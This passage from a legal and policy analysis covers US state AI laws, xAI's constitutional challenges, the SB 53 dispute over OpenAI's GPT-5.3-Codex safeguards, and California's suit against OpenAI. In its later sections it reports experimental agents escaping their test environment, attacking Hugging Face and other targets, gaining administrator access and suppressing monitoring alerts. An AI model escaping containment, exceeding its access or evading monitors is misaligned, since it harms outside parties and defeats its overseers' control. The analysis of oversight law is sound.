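|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor signs the Act and asks for changes |
| May 2025 | First rewrite fails |
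| August 2025 | Legislature postpones the Act to June 2026 |
| December 2025 | President Trump's executive order criticises the Act |
| March 2026 | Governor's working group proposes a replacement |
| 9 April 2026 | xAI sues |
| 24 April 2026 | Justice Department moves to join the lawsuit |
| 14 May 2026 | Repeal and replacement |

The working group published its proposal, which dropped the duty of reasonable care, before xAI sued, so the lawsuit can't explain the main change. It might explain why the replacement passed after the previous year's attempt failed, since legislators now faced two opponents in court. But they also had a deadline at the end of June, and the legislative session was about to finish. Federal pressure had also started before the lawsuit, when the December order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and mentioned Colorado's.

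The lawsuit probably made the repeal somewhat more likely, but the evidence for a larger effect is weak. Companies had been lobbying against the Act for two years, and that lobbying seems to have mattered more.

The new law requires companies to tell people when an automated system helps to make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, they can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for a human review. In the hiring example, the developer no longer has to show that it took reasonable care to prevent the gap, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

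It is much easier to check whether a company sent a notice than whether it was careful. But the replacement still has vague terms. It covers systems that "materially influence" a decision and requires human review to be "meaningful". If a recruiter spends 20 seconds confirming the software's rejection, that review might not count as meaningful.

The attorney general has proposed rules to supply more detail and held a hearing on them on 26 October 2026. Business groups complained there about possible conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, less than ten weeks after the hearing.

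Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the litigation was still open in October and enforcement remained suspended. Courts normally dismiss a challenge to a repealed law as moot, so xAI would have to show that the new law harms it in a similar way. The case may well end without a ruling on whether "reasonable care" is too vague for an AI law.

### California's "high-level summary"

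xAI's oldest case, *xAI v. Bonta*, concerns a duty to publish information. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their systems. The summary has to cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it.

AB 2013 precisely lists the topics that a developer's summary of its training data must cover. But Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, pointed out that the statute does not specify how detailed the summary must be and that the attorney general had issued no guidance. A developer could describe its sources as "publicly available websites", or it could name the 10,000 websites that supplied the most text. AB 2013 also has no penalties of its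 own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the duty began. It argued that AB 2013 forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. The last two arguments get in each other's way. If nobody can tell how much detail the law requires, xAI can't easily show that it requires trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted fairly general summaries, and Sokhansanj argued that xAI's trade secret claim would be much weaker if the state accepted them.

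Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction in early March 2026. He wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. A company that sues before enforcement often must argue from hypotheticals, because no official has yet rejected a summary or demanded a particular secret.

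The judge also treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than political speech. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny instead, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and goes hardly any further than that interest requires. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), by the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supports a more relaxed test for laws that require companies to give people accurate information about products.

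The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Her question matters more than whether xAI must publish one summary, because if the state can require 12 facts about training data, it can presumably require more. xAI wants a limit on that power. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

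xAI has gained little delay from this case. The duty stayed in force throughout, and Popular AI notes that xAI has published a summary of its own, which describes its sources in broad groups. The lawsuit makes more sense as an attempt to win a precedent. Sokhansanj warned that xAI's free speech argument, if accepted, could threaten other disclosure laws, including New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.

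California could remove most of the vagueness by issuing a form that specifies what developers must disclose. The European Commission issued a template in July 2025 for a similar duty in the AI Act, and it requires large developers to list the top 10% of the internet domains they collected data from. A form like this could weaken xAI's vagueness claim but strengthen its trade secret claim, because xAI could point to a specific list it would have to disclose.

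### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's law is much more specific. It forbids website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate body part when the original photo does not. The penalty can reach $500,000 per violation. Legislators passed the ban by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

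xAI sued the attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free speech arguments in the complaint, with no claim of vagueness. xAI says that the ban singles out speech by its content and is overbroad, meaning that it forbids a lot of speech the Constitution protects. A satirist who uses AI to show a politician as the naked emperor of the fairy tale might break it, for example, if the picture is realistic enough.

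The ban is also partly vague. xAI told the appeals court that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against such pictures, and it has sued users it accuses of getting around them. If a user defeats a good filter, it is debatable whether xAI "let" them make the picture. Under a duty of reasonable care, the quality of the filter would be xAI's main defence. A flat ban may remove that defence, and if each image counted as a violation, 2,000 images could cost xAI $1 billion. A careful company can therefore have a stronger reason to sue over a precise rule than over a vague one.

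The state asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that xAI had no standing to sue. To establish standing, xAI has to show a credible threat of enforcement, which is awkward because it also maintains that its product blocks what the law forbids. But no filter is perfect, and the possible penalties are large enough to make xAI's fear of enforcement believable.

Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order, a short emergency block, on 31 July. On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction. He did not decide whether the ban was constitutional. He relied mainly on xAI's delay of almost three months after the governor signed the law, and found no irreparable harm. He wrote that the state had acted to protect the public from "undisputed harm" (MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026)).

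xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, put the ban on hold while the appeal continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)). The judges may have thought that the free speech claim was strong, or that Judge Frank had been too strict about the delay. Either way, the most precise of the three laws had applied for only two months.

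The revenue at stake was probably small, because Minnesota has under 2% of the American population and xAI had told the court that it would suspend features there to avoid fines. But the ban was the first of its kind in the country, and other states may copy it if it survives, so xAI may be, in Galanter's terms, playing for rules. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the federal government filed in support of xAI.

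### The arguments that precise wording leaves

| | Colorado | California | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested duty | Take "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination | Publish a "high-level summary" of training data | Do not let users create fake nude images of real people |
| Vagueness claim | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Free speech claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other claims | Interstate commerce, equal protection | Trade secrets | None listed |
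| Result by early December 2026 | Enforcement suspended, Act replaced, no ruling on vagueness | Injunction refused, decision on appeal awaited | Injunction refused, then granted for the appeal |

The precise wording of Minnesota's law removed the vagueness claim but left the free speech claim, which appears in all three lawsuits. A state that loses on vagueness can pass the same duty again in clearer words, so a company can gain more by winning on free speech, which may prevent the state from imposing the duty at all.

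These cases do not show that precise laws are easier to block, because xAI chose which laws to attack and three lawsuits by one company are a small sample. What a law regulates probably matters more than how it is worded. Minnesota restricted images and California required publication, and both affect speech directly. Orders to encrypt a model's parameters or limit which employees can copy them would give a developer much less basis for a First Amendment challenge. Many frontier AI laws instead rely on published frameworks and reports, which are easier to require and check. Developers can challenge these duties as compelled speech even when they are clearly written.

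Timing also affected the results. In Minnesota, xAI lost its first two rulings because it waited until the last week before the law took effect. In California, it sued before any enforcement, so it had no concrete dispute to describe. A legislature can leave a long period between passing a law and applying it, so that companies have time to ask what vague terms mean. A judge will then be less sympathetic to a company that waits until the last few days to sue. But a long period also delays the law's intended protection, and Colorado's legislature used the time to replace its law before it had ever applied.

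## California's SB 53 and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, used the "reasonable care" standard that xAI attacked in Colorado. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent a "critical harm", such as a chemical attack with mass casualties. A late version would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling such a harm. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which omits both duties and requires each large developer to write and follow its own safety rules.

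SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Within six weeks, OpenAI and a watchdog group were arguing about what OpenAI's own rules meant.

### From reasonable care to written promises

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, had already changed the main standard in SB 1047 once. Before the final amendment, the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" about the risk from their models. Opponents, including researchers at Caltech, objected that nobody could guarantee the safety of every possible use, although the bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* suggests that this misunderstanding contributed to the removal of the phrase. The amendment replaced it with "reasonable care", a standard already familiar to judges.

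Suppose criminals use a frontier model to shut down a power grid. Under SB 1047, a court would have asked what a careful developer would have tested and blocked before releasing the model. Under SB 53, the court would instead ask what this developer had promised to test and block, and whether it did.

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't argue that only the original training run matters. In July 2025 the bill's revenue threshold was $100 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

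A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than $1 billion of damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

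SB 53 does not require a developer's approach to be good. A developer could promise a single afternoon of testing for each model, explain how that reflects industry practice, and comply by doing that testing. The legislature wrote in its introductory findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the findings create no duty. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, praised it for preserving developers' flexibility.

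SB 53 still contains some vague standards. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. OpenAI earned that much in about ten minutes at its November 2026 rate. Wiener said at a hearing recorded by CalMatters that the bill would no longer let the Attorney General issue regulations. An unclear framework can therefore be clarified only if the developer rewrites it or a court interprets it.

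### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). High is a level in OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when a model has become dangerous and which safeguards it then needs. A model reaches this level for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

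OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cybersecurity capability, so it treated the model as High as a precaution. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report, says the model was the first to pass all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. In one of them, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

The Preparedness Framework then calls for two kinds of safeguards. Misuse safeguards stop customers from using the model to attack others, and OpenAI described its own in detail. Misalignment safeguards protect against the model deceiving its developer, sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not put the required misalignment safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with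 SB 53, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI had anticipated the problem in a note in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

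| Where the wording appears | What it provides | How each side can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, safeguards for High cyber capability | Misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" | Midas Project: the requirement does not mention autonomy |
| Framework, the column beside it, on the risk | Models could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI: without autonomy, the risk does not arise |
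| Framework, separate entry on long-range autonomy | A "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High in any category | OpenAI: autonomy is what makes the report necessary. Midas Project: the cyber requirement must then add something |
| Framework, arguments that could show a model is safe | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" | OpenAI: autonomy matters. Midas Project: OpenAI has to demonstrate its absence |
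| System card, February 2026 | Safeguards needed only with long-range autonomy | OpenAI: this was always the meaning |

### Which reading is better

The requirement for misalignment safeguards applies only to large-scale internal deployment, which is already one condition. If OpenAI had wanted a second, it could have added the words "of models with long-range autonomy". On this view, the neighbouring column gives the reason for the safeguards and does not limit when they apply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (quoted by Nolan).

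The separate entry on long-range autonomy also supports the Midas Project's interpretation. If that entry means that any autonomous model with a High rating needs a misalignment report, then an autonomous model with a High cyber rating already needs one. OpenAI's interpretation would then make the cyber section's requirement almost redundant, and lawyers usually assume that each provision has a purpose. OpenAI could answer that the autonomy entry lists only "potential" responses, while the cyber section requires one of them.

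OpenAI's best argument is that its framework is meant to match safeguards to specific risks. The column heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific" guidelines, and the company identifies how a harm could plausibly happen in a given deployment before it chooses safeguards. If a model can't act alone for long enough to escape, a safeguard against its escape adds little protection.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, long before the dispute, concluded that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The "probably" helps OpenAI show that the text was unclear, but an attentive reader still leaned towards the Midas Project's interpretation, which fits the wording better.

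The fourth row of the table may matter more than the others because it affects who has to prove what. If the duty applies only to models with long-range autonomy, the Attorney General has to show that GPT-5.3-Codex had it. If a developer can instead satisfy the duty by showing that its model lacks this autonomy, OpenAI has to show that in a safeguards report. OpenAI admitted in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for such a report, because the monitoring checked the model's actions only afterwards and could not prevent harm.

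### Testing for long-range autonomy

Even under OpenAI's interpretation, someone has to decide how autonomous the model was. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test of autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs through a computer's command line. It said that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on measures of autonomous work.

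The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular used to test planning and recovery from errors. But American government testers found that the model kept producing new results after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI itself wrote that the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

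A judge might also notice that OpenAI handled uncertainty differently for two capabilities. It could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that the model did. It also could not properly measure long-range autonomy, but it assumed that the model lacked that capability. The framework does not clearly forbid this, and a company can't treat every unproven ability as real. Still, the cautious assumption would have been more burdensome for OpenAI in the case of autonomy, because the company lacked the safeguards that assumption would have required.

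### What a court would have to decide

A court would first have to establish which document SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. In February, Nolan described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. By July, Nolan (2026) was calling the framework a voluntary commitment in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*. OpenAI did not publish a separate Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU's code of practice until 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), so the Preparedness Framework is most likely the document that applied in February.

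The court would then need a way to interpret unclear promises. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. When a law imposes penalties, they tend to resolve real doubt about its meaning in the defendant's favor. A framework under SB 53 resembles both, because the developer writes it but the state can punish a breach. OpenAI's private intention seems a poor guide under either approach. SB 53 makes companies publish their frameworks so that outsiders can check them, which outsiders could not do if the meaning depended on what the company privately intended.

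Under SB 53, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI did not need to do this if its note only clarified what the framework already meant. But if the note narrowed the duty, the company arguably changed its framework through a paragraph in another document.

The good-faith exception would only partly help OpenAI. It protects reasonable statements, so a sincere but mistaken claim of compliance might be lawful. It does not excuse a failure to follow the framework, although a judge could treat an honest mistake as less severe when setting the penalty. The law does not specify how to count violations, so one missing set of safeguards could be a single violation or a new one for every week of internal use.

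The complaint has had no known outcome. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The interpretation mattered far more to OpenAI than the low penalties, because it determined which later models would need costly safeguards. OpenAI kept its preferred interpretation without having to win a lawsuit, because nobody with the power to sue is known to have challenged it.

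### The same argument over later models

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. He and Calvin also thought the models had reached Critical, the framework's highest level. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it specified suitable safeguards.

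But Johnston conceded to Nolan that OpenAI could dispute this. One route to a Critical rating requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were serious enough. A developer can evidently write open-textured rules as easily as a legislature can. It can also replace them, and by August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

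The Midas Project made a more specific accusation in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework promises to assess each new model for four risks (cyber offence, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign it a tier from one to three for each risk. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counts at least three violations. OpenAI repeated that it was confident of its compliance and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

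This complaint looks stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because the developer's promise was precise this time, which leaves lawyers much less to interpret. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it made under its framework, and their results, by the time it releases a new model. Anyone can check whether a report contains a tier for loss of control. OpenAI could argue that its assessments under the Preparedness Framework serve the same purpose, but the Midas Project points out that those do not cover loss of control.

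### The intrusion that nobody had to report

SB 53's reporting deadlines are precise too. A developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold. If the state's interpretation is right, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, which the company disclosed on its own.

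The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Does the intrusion fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury" | No, nobody was physically hurt |
| Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No, the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No, for lack of an injury |
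| A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat its controls, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

The first three kinds depend on physical injury or enormous damage, so the intrusion falls outside them. Only the vaguest category might have covered it. A model that exploits a hidden flaw to leave its test environment has defeated its developer's controls, and one could call that deceptive. The category excludes behaviour during an evaluation meant to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills and presumably did not want them to attack another company. The state could have argued this but read the law narrowly instead, so OpenAI did not have to dispute what the definition means.

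California's legislators had considered a broader definition, so this gap was not simply a failure of foresight like the ones Hart described. In September 2025 they narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to another analysis by the California State Assembly. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* counted this among many last-minute changes to the bill. Under the narrower wording, developers don't have to report harmless malfunctions and the state doesn't have to review them, but a report about a dangerous escape is most useful before anyone has died.

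On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes that also did not trigger the law.

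A precise definition written just after an incident tends to fit that incident better than others. OpenAI's definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, where the models were looking for the answers to a test. It might not cover an escaped model that shuts down a hospital's computers without copying any files, because that attack might not compromise confidential information.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to ask for more regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an executive who said large companies could absorb the cost of such safeguards more easily than their competitors could. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI's commercial interest does not make the proposal a bad one, because the gap in the law is real.

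Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It would have let the state ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, regardless of what the company had promised. OpenAI could have litigated that question for years, though its lawyers would have had trouble arguing that it had tested carefully when the result was a days-long escape.

No amendment seems to have followed OpenAI's request, which came ten days before the legislature's two-year session ended. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, still listed better reporting of serious incidents among California's needs (Ziosi, 2026).

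### New York's RAISE Act

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it. New York was then still considering the RAISE Act, a bill much closer to SB 1047. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to remove the prohibition and bring the text close to California's.

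The prohibition, which New York dropped, would have given the state a power that California lacks. New York could have challenged the release of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, even if the developer's framework allowed the release. But the prohibition would also have invited disputes in which experts on both sides estimated the chance of a catastrophe, much as companies have disputed what counts as "appropriate" security under data protection law.

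New York's final RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The June 2025 version had allowed $10 million. The reporting deadline is one-fifth as long as California's, but it doesn't apply to incidents that fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident.

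The earlier New York bill also had a broader definition. It covered a model acting without a user's request if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Lawyers could argue about how much evidence is "demonstrable", but the definition didn't require anyone to have been injured. The attack on Hugging Face would have had a good chance of qualifying.

### Illinois and outside auditors

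Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

An auditor could have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project had to work from published documents, but an auditor with access to the company could have examined how widely its staff used the model, what the monitoring caught and how the Safety Advisory Group reached its view on autonomy. A good auditor would also notice when a requirement has two possible meanings, and could ask the company to choose one before releasing a model. If the case still went to court, the Attorney General could start from an expert's findings. The British data protection regulator had no such help when it fined DSG Retail,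 and it lost on most of its allegations.

An auditor still has to interpret the same words, and a judge may disagree with that interpretation. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, it can look for one that reads its framework generously. Annual audits are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a year-end auditor would have been checking safeguards for a model that OpenAI had already replaced.

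## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. The state had said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Bonta relied on two older and much vaguer laws. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which dates from 1933, forbids unfair business practices. Public nuisance law, which California codified in 1872, lets the state stop conduct that harms a whole community.

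### What the state alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested these models without safeguards that it builds into its public products. He also alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta counts about 700 attacking agents and roughly 17,600 hostile actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

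Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In some of the other incidents he describes, agents attacked foreign governments' health databases and gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. The total does not show how serious most of the incidents were. Finally, Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests.

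OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had announced the intrusion in July, so the two sides will probably argue more about whether it broke the law than about whether it happened.

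### "Unfair" and "unreasonable"

The UCL forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and each of the three words is a separate ground for a lawsuit. A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. "Unfair" reaches conduct that breaks no other law, and California's appeals courts still disagree about what it means in consumer cases. They have used three tests:

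| Test for "unfair" | What a judge might ask about OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The harm outweighs the usefulness of the conduct | Was the research worth the risk to other companies' computers? |
| The conduct offends a policy found in a specific law | Does the policy behind laws against hacking cover a company that loses control of its software? |
| Consumers suffer a substantial injury that they could not avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh | Were consumers injured, or only Hugging Face? |

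A public nuisance must interfere with the health, comfort or property of a community or a considerable number of people, and the courts require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. A factory whose smoke makes a neighbourhood ill is a clear case. To decide whether an interference is unreasonable, judges weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct.

The UCL and nuisance law are broader than SB 53, which mainly lets the state ask whether a developer kept its own promises. Under them, the state can ask whether OpenAI should have run these tests in this way at all, much as it could have under the vetoed SB 1047.

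### Whether the complaint relies on SB 53

The complaint's title page cites only the UCL and a nuisance provision, and Headwaters Wire lists no claim under SB 53. Bonta's office does name narrower statutes when it bases a case on them. Its complaint in *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, about computer code for 3D-printed guns, cited two sections of the Civil Code alongside the UCL.

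SB 53 could still support the case indirectly. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. If SB 53 required OpenAI to follow that framework, breaching it could also count as an "unlawful" practice under the UCL. But Bonta does not need to prove a violation of SB 53, because a company that publishes a safety promise and does not keep it may have deceived the public, whether or not a statute made the promise binding.

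Attorney General Rob Bonta may have had another option. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with him that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

### Why a state might choose older laws

The simplest explanation is that the state did not think SB 53's reporting duty covered the intrusion. The remedies also differ. SB 53 provides for a penalty, while the older laws also let a judge order a company to change how it works.

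Courts have interpreted the older laws for decades. The Attorney General also litigates repeatedly and so has a stake in precedent. An early defeat on SB 53's untested terms could weaken similar laws in other states.

General laws are also harder for developers to challenge. xAI claimed that a law on AI disclosures forced it to speak, but a developer can't claim that the ban on nuisances was written to control AI companies. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Bonta's argument that the technology may be new, but "California’s prohibitions against conduct that harms the public" are not. Florida made a similar choice in June when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under state laws, including those on unfair practices, negligence and nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

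One objection to the lawsuit is that it treats developers unfairly. California spent two years deciding what frontier developers must do, and its legislators dropped the general duty of care. If the state can still enforce much the same duty through the word "unfair", SB 53 gave developers little certainty. The case law is also less settled than its age suggests, because there are three competing tests for that word.

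Others can also use the UCL to sue AI developers. Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits completed a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the UCL alone. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped". The UCL can support both a claim about false advertising and a claim against frontier AI development as a whole, so judges have a great deal of discretion in applying it.

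### The first arguments in court

OpenAI can first argue that the lawsuit should fail even if every alleged fact is true, because SB 53 is the legislature's answer to these risks and a court should not add to it. California's Supreme Court held in 1999 that nobody can use the UCL against conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted, but it distinguished permitting conduct from not banning it. The legislature did not permit an intrusion by deciding that a developer need not report it, so the state has the stronger argument.

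The nuisance claim looks easier to challenge. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it would not extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI's case differs because its own systems did the damage during its own tests, which is more like a chemical leak than a sale. But the direct victim was a single company, and a public nuisance has to affect many people. The state therefore points to what rogue agents might do next to power grids, hospitals and banks (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Courts can act against a threatened nuisance, but OpenAI will argue that this one is speculative.

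### Control of the evidence

Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. He alleges that the company answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The state sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena, and a company could reasonably need longer to review its records of 80 incidents.

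Missing documents hurt the state more under a standard than under a rule. An official can prove that a developer missed a 15-day deadline with two dates, but to prove that a test was unreasonable, the official has to find out what the engineers knew, which precautions they considered, what those would have cost and who approved the test without them. Nearly all of this evidence is in OpenAI's files. Because the state has the burden of proof, a gap in the record usually helps the company.

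Suing gave Bonta stronger ways to get evidence from OpenAI. His lawyers can question its staff under oath, and a judge can order the company to produce documents and punish it for refusing. OpenAI can object that some files contain legal advice, trade secrets or security details that would help attackers. Some of these objections will be justified, but the parties may have to argue over them file by file.

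The state also has evidence from other sources, including Hugging Face and OpenAI's own publications. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. According to Boone, Bonta used this in the complaint.

### What OpenAI knew and what was adequate

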